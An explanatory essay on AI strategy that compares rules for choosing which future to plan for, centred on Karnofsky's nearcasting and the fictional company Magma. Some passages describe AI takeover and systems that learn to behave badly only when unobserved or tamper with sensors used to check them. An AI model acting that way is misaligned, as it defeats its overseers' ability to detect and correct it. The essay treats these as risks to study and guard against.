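# Choosing which AI future to prepare for by similarity to the present

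## The planning problem and four ways to answer it

Governments, AI companies, charities and individual researchers are preparing for AI systems far more capable than today's. Nobody knows when those systems will arrive, who will build them or by what method, so every plan depends on assumptions about the future, and a plan that suits one future may not help in another. A common approach is to prepare first for the future that requires the fewest changes from today's world, in which much more capable AI arrives soon and the training methods, companies and laws are the same as now. Other planners start with the worst case, the futures where success looks achievable, or the futures where their effort would make the most difference.

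### The basic terms

Most of this planning concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and described three kinds of system that would probably qualify. The first could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then causes such a change. The second could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for roughly what it costs to employ people. The third is AI surveillance or autonomous weapons that cause the change directly. A system could qualify without having a humanlike mind or being able to do everything humans can.

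"Transformative AI" refers to a larger change than newcomers tend to assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people took the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which is a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any that the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars caused.

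Timelines are beliefs about how long it will be until transformative AI arrives, usually stated as a probability distribution over years. They vary widely. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, is near the short end. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a 1-in-3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. At the long end, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute uses a strict definition, under which AI must beat a top-tenth professional at nearly all the desk work in every such occupation, for no more than five times the cost. On a looser question, closer to Karnofsky's, the same experts gave on average a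 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Short and long timelines therefore differ partly because they use different definitions.

There is also some reason to give the later dates less weight. The panel forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. An error over a few months does not translate directly into an error over decades, but this one suggests that the panel may underestimate how fast AI will progress.

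Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Its speed matters to planners because a slow takeoff gives institutions time to notice problems and use controllable AI systems to work on them. A slower takeoff would probably also come later. If each improvement in AI is hard and expensive, transformative AI arrives later and progress beyond human level takes longer.

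The current paradigm is building AI through learning and search, scaled up with computing power, data and better algorithms. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. It could happen if systems end up with their own objectives and can pursue them despite human resistance.

### Why a planner has to choose

Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects. It can recruit undergraduates and train them in AI safety research, who would begin useful work in about four years, or it can pay experienced researchers to plan in detail how to reduce risk with existing techniques. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the students will graduate too late. If it arrives in twenty, some of them will be running research groups and training students of their own, while much of the detailed planning will be out of date.

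Real projects also differ in which future they suit. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to students and support for early-career politicians, who need time to reach influential offices, look much less valuable in the 2027 world. Detailed plans that use techniques that already exist look most valuable in that world.

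Planning for the wrong future can do harm as well as waste effort. For example, the US restricts exports of advanced chips to hold back Chinese AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that this policy may well have backfired if transformative AI comes only in 2035, because China will have had both a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

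Factors other than timing can also make a good action harmful. In the Cold Takes blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky contrasted a "caution" view with a "competition" view. People with the caution view mainly fear that haste will end in AI takeover, so they want to slow development and build trust between governments. Those with the competition view mainly fear that an authoritarian state will lead, so they want to speed up AI development in a better country and often favour a more adversarial foreign policy. Each approach looks harmful to the other side, and which is better depends largely on how hard it is to make AI systems do what their builders intend. In an informal survey that Karnofsky cited, specialists' estimates of the chance that this problem will drastically worsen the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

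Karnofsky's partial solution was to look for actions that help on either view, such as technical research on the problem itself and efforts to make governments more thoughtful. Planners must still choose among these actions, which compete for the same people and money and produce results at different speeds. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better because, as Ord argues, it probably won't clear until the events are happening, when only crude responses remain.

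### Which future is likely, and where effort helps

The standard way to compare plans under uncertainty is to add up what each would achieve in every future, giving more weight to likelier futures:

*Value of a plan = Σ (probability of a future × effect of the plan in that future)*

The symbol Σ means "sum over all the futures being considered". Suppose the charity considers only two futures, transformative AI in two years or in twenty, and we use invented points to measure the good each project does.

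| Project | Effect if two years remain | Effect if twenty years remain | Value if two years has a 30% chance | Value if two years has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train students | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Fund experienced researchers | 6 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Training is the better project if the short future has a 30% probability and the worse one at 70%, with a tie at about 57%, so beliefs about timelines can decide the choice. But if the probability stays at 30% and so many other people enter the field over twenty years that the charity's students add only 4 points instead of 10, training's expected value falls to 2.8 points. The experienced researchers then become the better choice, even though beliefs about timelines haven't changed. A planner therefore needs to estimate both how likely each future is and how much effort would help in it.

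(The formula as written also assumes that the plan leaves the probabilities alone. A campaign to slow AI development aims precisely at changing them, and for such a plan one has to use the probabilities as they would stand once the campaign has happened.)

Ord's own example is a book, which needs about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so even if a book that comes too late is worthless, writing one keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord once thought there was no time for another book and now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. The result depends on the timeline, though. Ord's median year is 2038. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and under his distribution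 the same book would lose more than half its value.

The most likely date is a poor substitute for the sum over all possible dates. Ord split Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore 65% of the probability.

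Ord also suspects that much of the public disagreement over timelines comes from people answering different questions. People who say AI could transform the world within a few years often mean that the chance is real and the stakes are huge, while those who reply that ten or twenty years is more likely are talking only about probability, so both can be right. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came close to acknowledging this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026). Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, and Erdil 10–20%, to a runaway loop of AI improving AI within about three years, but they agreed that society needs a sensible plan in either case. Even a 15% chance of a danger this large justifies a good deal of preparation, though it does not settle how much should go to slower projects.

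### The four rules

Nobody can calculate the whole sum, because it requires a probability and an effect for every future, so planners use simpler rules. The *closest to the present* rule selects the near scenario, the imagined future that needs the fewest changes from today's world. Planners who use it ask what to do if today's companies, laws and training methods are still in place when transformative AI arrives. The *worst-case* rule selects the future in which the damage would be greatest, even if that future is unlikely. Planners who use it prefer the plan that does best there and accept doing less well elsewhere. The *most achievable* rule selects futures in which success looks within reach, because effort in a hopeless future achieves nothing. Someone who thinks takeover is almost certain if AI comes soon would therefore plan for AI coming later. The *highest-leverage* rule selects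 the future in which a given effort improves the outcome most, whether things there would probably go well anyway or probably go badly.

The rules leave out different parts of the formula. Worst-case planning omits probability. Planning for leverage includes the effect of effort, but planners must add probability before they can use it to set a budget. Achievability is a rough and risky proxy for the effect of effort, because success that comes easily may not need extra work. Similarity to the present measures neither probability nor the effect of effort. It selects the future that people can describe best, so its defenders also need to argue that this future is fairly probable or that effort would achieve more there.

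### Three uses of the similarity rule

People use similarity to the present in three ways, and most disputes about it run them together.

One use is as a prediction that the world will look much as it does now when transformative AI arrives. This is more believable for earlier dates. Ord thinks that if transformative AI came in 2028, the US president, the major players and the main technologies would likely be the same. There is much less reason for confidence about 2035, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. "If AI comes soon, it will come into a familiar world" is therefore a much safer claim than "AI will come soon, into a familiar world", which also depends on the date being right. Even in a familiar world, the pace of AI progress may be unfamiliar. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored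 forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that experts, the public and above all superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical prediction) had underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and slightly overestimated it.

Planners can also use similarity as a working assumption, without predicting that the future will resemble the present. A company's security team writing rules for next year's models must assume something about how the company will train them, and today's methods are the only ones the team can describe in enough detail to write rules for. A useful objection to such a plan would show that it loses too much of its value if a different future comes about, not just that the methods may change. The rules are worth writing on a shaky assumption if they would still do some good under a new training method, but may not be if they would give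 false comfort.

A planner can also use similarity to choose a first exercise. The planner solves the case that is easiest to picture, then changes the assumptions one at a time to see which conclusions still hold. Karnofsky's nearcasting, the practice of working out what to do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, is mainly an example of this approach. The exercise can teach something even if its starting premise is false, but it goes wrong if the planner never changes the assumptions.

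A critic can reasonably object that governments, chip supplies and training methods will all have changed by 2035. This is a good argument against predicting that the future will resemble the present, but it has little force against assuming so as a planning exercise. The exercise becomes a bet, however, if a planner never relaxes the assumption and after two years has committed the whole budget to the near scenario. The planner can then no longer answer the critic by saying "it was only an assumption". Like any bet on a single future, this one needs a high probability or unusually high leverage to justify it.

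Whether the charity should train the students depends on how its directors are using the two-year timeline. If they predict transformative AI within two years, and are well past 57% sure of it, they should drop the training. If they merely assume two years so that the experienced researchers can plan for something definite, they have learned nothing yet about whether to train anyone. If two years was a first exercise, they should next repeat the comparison with twenty years, where the training does five times as much good on the original figures.

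## Describing the future closest to today

So far the charity's directors have only a number, two years. The researchers they fund also need a description of the near scenario to decide which training methods to study and which companies and governments to plan around. Karnofsky's nearcasting is the best-developed way of writing such a description.

### The procedure

Karnofsky took the name "nearcasting" from "nowcasting". FiveThirtyEight's Now-Cast, for example, estimated who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting who will win on election day. The comparison favors nearcasting a little, because election nowcasters have polls to work from and can eventually check their estimates against the vote. Nobody can check a nearcast of transformative AI that way until transformative AI arrives.

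In practice a nearcaster takes four steps:

1. List the features of today's world that matter to the decision. For the charity these might be how companies train AI, how many companies are close to the lead, and what the law demands of them.
2. Hold those features fixed.
3. Change only what transformative AI requires. The systems must be far more capable than today's, but they need not come from a new kind of company or arrive under new laws.
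4. Write down the result as a concrete situation, in which somebody in particular has a decision to make.

The third step takes the most judgement, because some changes bring others with them. If AI is close to automating science, businesses will already have found many uses for it, so the economy can't stay exactly as it is. Karnofsky was more comfortable predicting what a technology will be able to do at a given price than which products people will take up, so he left product adoption vague. Predictions that sound similar can also differ in difficulty. It is reasonable to predict that the world will warm over the coming decades, but very hard to say whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

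Karnofsky writes nearcasts in the present tense and with few caveats, so readers can mistake a first exercise for a prediction. In a nearcast, "the alignment problem is difficult" means that making AI systems pursue what people intend is difficult in the picture of the future that comes most easily to mind.

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued for an earlier, narrower version of this idea called "prosaic AI alignment", meaning research on the alignment problem that assumes developers will reach human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano gave that assumption a more than 10% chance of being true, and thought this scenario should be the largest focus of alignment research. The assumption fixes only the method. It leaves open who builds the AI, in what year and under which government, so a change of government would not undermine the research. Karnofsky's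 version also fixes the company, its competitors and much of the surrounding world. That makes it useful for more decisions, but also means more of its assumptions could turn out to be wrong.

### Magma, a year before transformative AI

Karnofsky's main nearcast dates from 2022 and concerns a fictional AI company, Magma. The company and its training method come from researcher Ajeya Cotra's earlier analysis of how ordinary AI development could end in AI takeover. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build AI within about a year that can do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. They train it by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people give the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a very wide range of work, and training pushes it towards whatever earns approval.

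Magma could also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor releasing something similar and less safe in the meantime, either because Magma is well ahead or because its closest competitors are about as cautious.

Most other things are as they were in 2022. Engineers may have found better designs for neural networks, but models still gain their abilities by trial and error, and people still understand little of what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses, but it has not yet pushed economic growth above 30% a year, very roughly ten times the current rate, or given anyone a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

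*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) works out what Magma should do. It starts from Cotra's conclusion that the straightforward path leads to systems that try to overpower humanity. Punishing bad behaviour whenever supervisors catch it would not fix this, because it would also train the systems to behave badly only when they could get away with it. Magma may therefore cause the catastrophe by deploying its AI, which Karnofsky calls action risk, but if it holds back, someone less careful may cause it instead (inaction risk).

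Karnofsky argues that Magma should build systems safe enough to help with the second risk. These systems could find and patch security holes before a hostile AI exploits them. They could speed up alignment research, which Magma could then share with its competitors, or help design ways for companies to check on one another without giving away trade secrets. Karnofsky also considers using them to help a government stop dangerous projects around the world, but says this raises many concerns of its own.

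None of this works unless Magma can trust the systems, so much of the analysis is about what to train for. Ideally, the AI would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing, but Magma has no good way to test for that because people don't know what they would want with that understanding. More modest properties look somewhat easier to check, such as honesty, corrigibility (allowing people to alter the system or shut it down) and legibility. If Magma asked for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best on the market, an illegible system might return baffling code, step-by-step orders for factory workers, and an assurance that its instructions have always worked before. A legible system would explain enough of the engineering for a human team to finish the design.

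To get these properties, Magma could split AI-written code into pieces small enough for people to check, set one AI to argue against another, and examine the systems' internal states as well as their answers. It could also test them in strange situations to see what fails. If the danger remained, Magma should publish the evidence and press for an industry-wide slowdown. Karnofsky judged the risk in this scenario serious but not inevitable. He thought the outcome would depend heavily on how cautious the main companies and governments were, whether AI abilities jumped, and how well AI systems could police one another. A companion piece, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, uses the same scenario to consider when Magma should deploy its systems.

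The plan is far more specific than anything one could write for "advanced AI, some time this century". But it depends heavily on the assumption that the company has 6 to 24 months to spare. A company without that time could do little of what the plan describes. Karnofsky couldn't infer the length of the delay from the world of 2022, which shows that even a careful nearcaster has to invent some of the most important features of the scenario.

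### The fast takeoff inside the scenario

Karnofsky pointed out the larger difficulty that the scenario implies a fast takeoff. If the world has changed little and transformative AI is a year away, nearly all the change must happen very quickly. He named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ from the scenario.

The more the world just before transformative AI looks like today, the more it has to change in the following year. Suppose, for illustration, that a year before AI can do all of the world's research, it does 10% of it. AI then takes over the other 90 percentage points within twelve months. If it were already doing 70%, only 30 points would be left, but laboratories would have reorganised, many scientists would have changed jobs, and politicians would have been arguing about it for years. A future chosen because it starts out similar to the present is therefore among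 the least similar in its speed of change.

Karnofsky expected the real transition to be much faster than most people imagine, though not quite as fast as in this scenario. He kept the scenario partly because a single momentous decision is easier to think through than a long series of small ones, in which a company repeatedly decides whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. That is a fair defence of the scenario as a first exercise, but the instruction to "hold today's world fixed" remains ambiguous because today's world is already changing. A planner could project the present forward by assuming that the law stays as it is, or by assuming that legislatures keep passing AI laws at their recent rate, which after five years would produce a very different set of laws.

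### Similar in which respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought every appeal to similarity had this kind of ambiguity. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), he wrote that he was certain the future would be like the past, but not at all sure in what way. His example is a graph with several measurements lying on a straight line. The next point could fall on the same line, but wherever it falls, some curve will join it to the others. Predicting that things will continue as before therefore rules out nothing unless we specify which line or curve they will follow.

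Counting shared properties doesn't show which future is most like the present. Goodman treated membership of any possible group of things as a property. In a universe of only three objects, any two would share exactly two properties: membership of the group containing just that pair, and membership of the group of all three. With *n* objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count every future is equally similar to the present.

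Counting only the important properties does not settle which things are most alike, because importance depends on who is comparing them. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in, a bystander may notice a bag's shape and colour, the pilot cares mostly about its weight, and its owner wants to know where it is going. They may therefore disagree about which bags are most alike.

Goodman's conclusion that philosophers should give up similarity seems too strong, because psychologists have since built exact measures of it. In the best known, which Amos Tversky published in 1977, shared features increase the similarity of two things, features that only one of them has reduce it, and the weight of each feature can change with the context. Such a measure is usable once someone has chosen the features and weights, but in planning, the dispute is usually about those choices.

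Suppose we give two imagined worlds made-up scores, from 0 (no difference) to 3 (hardly recognisable), for how much each has changed from today by the time transformative AI arrives. It arrives soon and abruptly in world A, and later and gradually in world B.

| Feature | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 0 | 1 |
| Developers | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 2 |
| Economy | 0 | 2 |
| Public awareness | 1 | 2 |
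| Speed of change | 3 | 1 |
| Total if every feature counts equally | 5 | 9 |

World A looks much closer. But if speed counts *w* times as much as each other feature, world A's distance from today becomes 2 + 3*w* and world B's becomes 8 + *w*. Both distances are 11 points when *w* is 3, and world B is closer when *w* is greater than 3.

The list of features matters as much as the weights, because splitting a feature can change the result without adding any information about the future. Splitting "economy" into jobs, growth and energy, with the same scores on each, raises the total for world B's other features from 8 to 12 and moves the tie to *w* = 5. Splitting "speed" instead into the pace of research, of business and of politics makes the worlds tie without any weighting.

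It is sensible to weight each feature by how much the plan would have to change if that feature changed. Researchers who study today's training methods would give heavy weight to the training method, which makes world A the near scenario. Officials who need two years to pass a law might weight speed five times as heavily as anything else, which puts world A 17 points away and world B 13. World B is closer for the officials because their usual procedures would still work there, but that shouldn't reassure them. It may be a reason to think more about world A, where the law would come too late.

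### A quiet world until the breakthrough

World A closely resembles one of the three routes to very advanced AI sketched in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). On this path, the "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI extremely quickly. Superintelligent systems then arrive suddenly, while the world's main decision-making institutions are still much as they are now. For this path, Forethought advises preparing above all to automate safety research, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. It makes more sense to leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help with them.

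On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI takes on increasingly large tasks in many industries well before any such explosion. People learn by trial and error how to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. Research speeds up in every field, some people become enormously rich and many lose their jobs. By the time AI can match people at all tasks, it is a much bigger political issue and different groups may hold power. On this path, useful work today would include legal and technical rules for AI agents, and measures to stop power from concentrating in a few hands.

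In the third path, "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, for better or worse, as it becomes part of the platforms they already rely on. If this goes well, governments and companies will understand their situation better than anyone can now, and agreements that look hopeless today may become feasible. Planners should lay the groundwork for such agreements, rely less on plans that assume decisions will be made as they are today, and guard against AI assistants that mislead their users.

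Forethought argues that anyone who says "just focus on AGI" is implicitly assuming the silent path, unless the same actions would be best on the other paths too, which it doubts. It finds the case for that assumption weak, because today's systems already look close to the kinds that could transform the economy or public debate, and technologies seldom make large jumps. It suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture. This criticism applies to nearcasting, although Karnofsky was open about starting with the easy case.

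Forethought's other point, that people may partly control the order of events, is harder to fit into nearcasting. If the silent path is unusually dangerous, one response is to speed up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate, so that they arrive first. A planner who assumes the world will stay as it is until the breakthrough will miss this option, because that assumption rules out the change the plan would make.

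### A world where adoption stays slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a different part of the present to continue. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They think AI could eventually change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades.

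They separate advances in AI methods from the later stages at which those methods affect people's lives. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's tests, partly because the data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases.

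Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, so it is limited evidence of current use. They updated the economic evidence in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

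These figures fit slow adoption and are some evidence that the turbocharged economy hasn't begun. They don't distinguish slow adoption from the silent path, because the economy also looks ordinary on that path until the breakthrough.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research on how people actually misuse AI and requiring companies to report failures. Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm. Many of the measures they list, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, should help whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher, and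 that a society relying on it would be very vulnerable once a model leaked.

By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were also arguing that slow adoption protects jobs but does not protect against misuse, a distinction that was easy to miss in the first essay. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change their workflows. The defence against misuse is to strengthen the targets. Schools, hospitals and power grids need AI-assisted security testing, and companies that sell synthetic DNA need to screen their orders better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that letting the government test models before release could give defenders useful time. They object to broader restrictions, partly because freely downloadable models are, by their estimate, only months behind the best ones. If that is right, a company in Magma's position could not rely on its technical lead for a delay of 6 to 24 months, and most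 of the delay would have to come from its competitors' caution.

### Where the two camps agree

The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research within a couple of years, is close to the silent path. Despite their disagreements, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both groups agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people at virtually everything, and does so faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI came within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

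They disagree about how anyone could get there. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers can't produce strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. Kokotajlo and the other *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. In November 2025 two of his co-authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than Kokotajlo's 2030. Both groups expect AI to reach top marks on most existing tests soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think those marks are weak evidence of how well AI can do real jobs, while the *AI 2027* authors treat some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

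Narayanan has since put a condition on the normal view. In a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he also said he wasn't losing sleep over AI that improves itself. The abstract for his May seminar (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) describes AI automating most cognitive labour as a serious possibility, but says the effects are still likely to unfold over decades. So both camps can start from the same description of the next few years and disagree about whether to expect a break in it.

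A planner can do a lot without settling that question. Kapoor and colleagues all want independent audits of advanced AI, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and officials who understand the technology. They all regard the alignment problem as unsolved and would not give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also agree that rapid, secret improvement of AI would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

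Open models are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor favour more competition, including the release of models that anyone can download. They say this would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments will have years to do that if adoption stays slow, but on the silent path they might have months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

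## Reasons for preparing for it first

People who prepare for the near scenario first give four main reasons. It is the easiest future to think through. Designing a safeguard requires some picture of how developers build the AI. Work on distant problems tends to miss its target. And if AI does arrive soon, it will be too late to start planning then. These reasons concern what planners are able to think about or how much good their effort would do, not how likely the near scenario is.

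### One large decision is easier than twenty small ones

As Karnofsky points out, Magma's single decision is easier to analyse than a long series. Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row can go more than a million ways (2²⁰), compared with two for a single decision, and each release also changes the customers, competitors and rules the company faces at the next one. In a familiar setting, the planner can also check many details against real companies and laws instead of making them up.

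This argument is only about which future is easier to think about, and a future that is hard to analyse may be easier to survive. A company that releases twenty systems can watch how the first nineteen behave and fix what goes wrong, while Magma may get only one attempt. But if every release looks only slightly riskier than the last, there may never be an obvious moment to stop. A planner who studies Magma learns how to test a system before trusting it, which is useful in either world, but not how to notice risk that builds up gradually.

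Karnofsky himself raised a deeper worry, that people may reason badly about any hypothetical future, however familiar. Much of the most impressive human knowledge rests on observation and experiment, and he expected nearcasts to be far less trustworthy than good natural science and to look silly in places with hindsight. He replied that the case against futurists is weaker than people assume. *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reported scores for the nonfiction predictions of mid-20th-century science-fiction writers, whose record was neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky also thought that much valuable work has come from people who took up a neglected question and tried to be reasonable about it, without a proven method.

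The record is too limited to settle this. Others who have scored futurists rate them much lower. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many forecasts were too vague to judge. A nearcast also ends in advice for a situation that may never occur, and scores for predictions are a poor guide to the quality of advice.

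If people are bad at reasoning about hypotheticals, they should trust every plan for future AI less, but that isn't a reason to start with a future less like the present. Someone planning for AI in 2045 is also reasoning about a hypothetical, and has to invent more of it.

### Safeguards need a model of the AI

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues plan on the assumption that developers will keep using the current paradigm. They think this assumption is plausible, but they also defend it as practical, because nobody could work out effective safeguards without a basic model of how developers will build AI.

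Their own reasoning depends on a model of how the AI learns, and without one they could not have taken even the first step. If AI systems learn from feedback, someone has to judge accurately whether each action was good. As the systems overtake their human judges, the judges will need help from AI. That help will be expensive, so a cheaper system should monitor the outputs and pass on only the most suspicious cases.

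The argument shows that safety engineers need some model of AI to design for, but not that it must be today's AI. They could describe a different kind of AI and design for that, although they couldn't run experiments on it. The argument is also much weaker outside engineering. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers works in much the same way whatever training method their company uses.

Christiano's 2016 case for prosaic alignment puts a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting until they know what the AI will look like. Suppose the most likely of several designs has a 25% chance of being used. Researchers who work on that design keep at least a quarter of the expected value they would have had with perfect knowledge, so knowing the design in advance could make their work at most four times as valuable. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the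 probability of the most likely design. This assumes that solving the problem matters equally under every design. The limit can also be high when there are many candidates. If *p* is 2%, for example, knowing the design could make the work up to fifty times as valuable.

Christiano's guess has held up well so far. *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research that is very critical of the field, grants that companies have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But it also argues that Christiano's framing presented work on prosaic AI and attempts to understand intelligence as alternatives, which hid the option of using a better understanding of intelligence to make prosaic AI safe. A planner can therefore be right about how developers will build AI and still overlook a promising way to align it.

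### The streetlight objection

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) retells the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth thinks most of the field similarly works on easy problems instead of those that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

The explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces small but tangible results and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but not whether his work matters. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, even if nobody decided that easy problems were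 more important. Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, can't see how to begin solving this, and goes back to something easier. She can then tell herself that her work will help with near-term AI, which will solve the hard part.

The near scenario is very easy to work on, because researchers can experiment on existing models and policy staff can telephone existing companies. People would therefore produce a lot of work on it whether or not it mattered, so the amount of such work is no evidence of its importance. *What just happened?* adds that, with so many possible futures, people can nearly always find one that makes the work they already wanted to do look valuable.

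Wentworth grants that the easy problems might still be the right ones. A later reviewer of the essay went further and called much of what it criticises "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp and an 80% chance that they are in the park. The reviewer's reply works if an hour's search would find keys under the lamp 90% of the time but keys in the dark park only 10% of the time.

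| | Chance of finding the keys under the lamp | Chance of finding them in the park |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 18% | 8% |
| Second hour, after finding nothing under the lamp | 2% | 10% |

A man who has lost his keys can reasonably look under a streetlamp first, even if they are probably elsewhere, as long as he doesn't know they aren't there and moves on after an hour. Similarly, planners can start with the AI future most like the present because it is easier to work on, even if it is unlikely, but that ease doesn't justify staying with it. Deciding when to move on is harder for planners because they seldom get a clear sign that a search has failed.

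### Short sight about distant problems

In his 2014 essay "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk", Ord argued that early work is nearsighted. The further away a problem is, the less people know about what will help, so an hour's work today is likely to achieve less than an hour's work shortly before the problem arrives. This is a claim about leverage. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built it into a comparison between safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years and work for AI that arrives in the five decades after that:

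*Value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = P × N × R*

*P* is the probability of early AI divided by the probability of later AI. *N* is how relevant today's work would be to early AI, compared with later AI. *R* is how many times more work the later problem will attract in total. It matters because extra work adds less to a larger total.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. Their median for *P* was 0.22, meaning they thought early AI was about a fifth as likely as later AI. Five of them estimated *N* without discussing it first, and gave 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Multiplying the median of 1.5 by the probability ratio gives 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33, so on probability and nearsightedness together, work on early AI is worth a third as much as work on later AI. For *N* alone to outweigh the low probability, it would have to exceed 4.5, higher than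 anyone's estimate. The full model favoured early AI only because of *R*, which had a median of 10, and Forethought has since questioned whether short timelines offer more leverage overall.

People now expect AI much sooner than they did in 2015. For someone who thinks early and later AI equally likely, an *N* of 1.5 makes work on early AI 1.5 times as valuable as work on later AI, other things being equal. Nearsightedness can therefore decide between the two when the choice is close, but it is weak evidence even then, because it rests on five quick guesses, one of which favors later AI.

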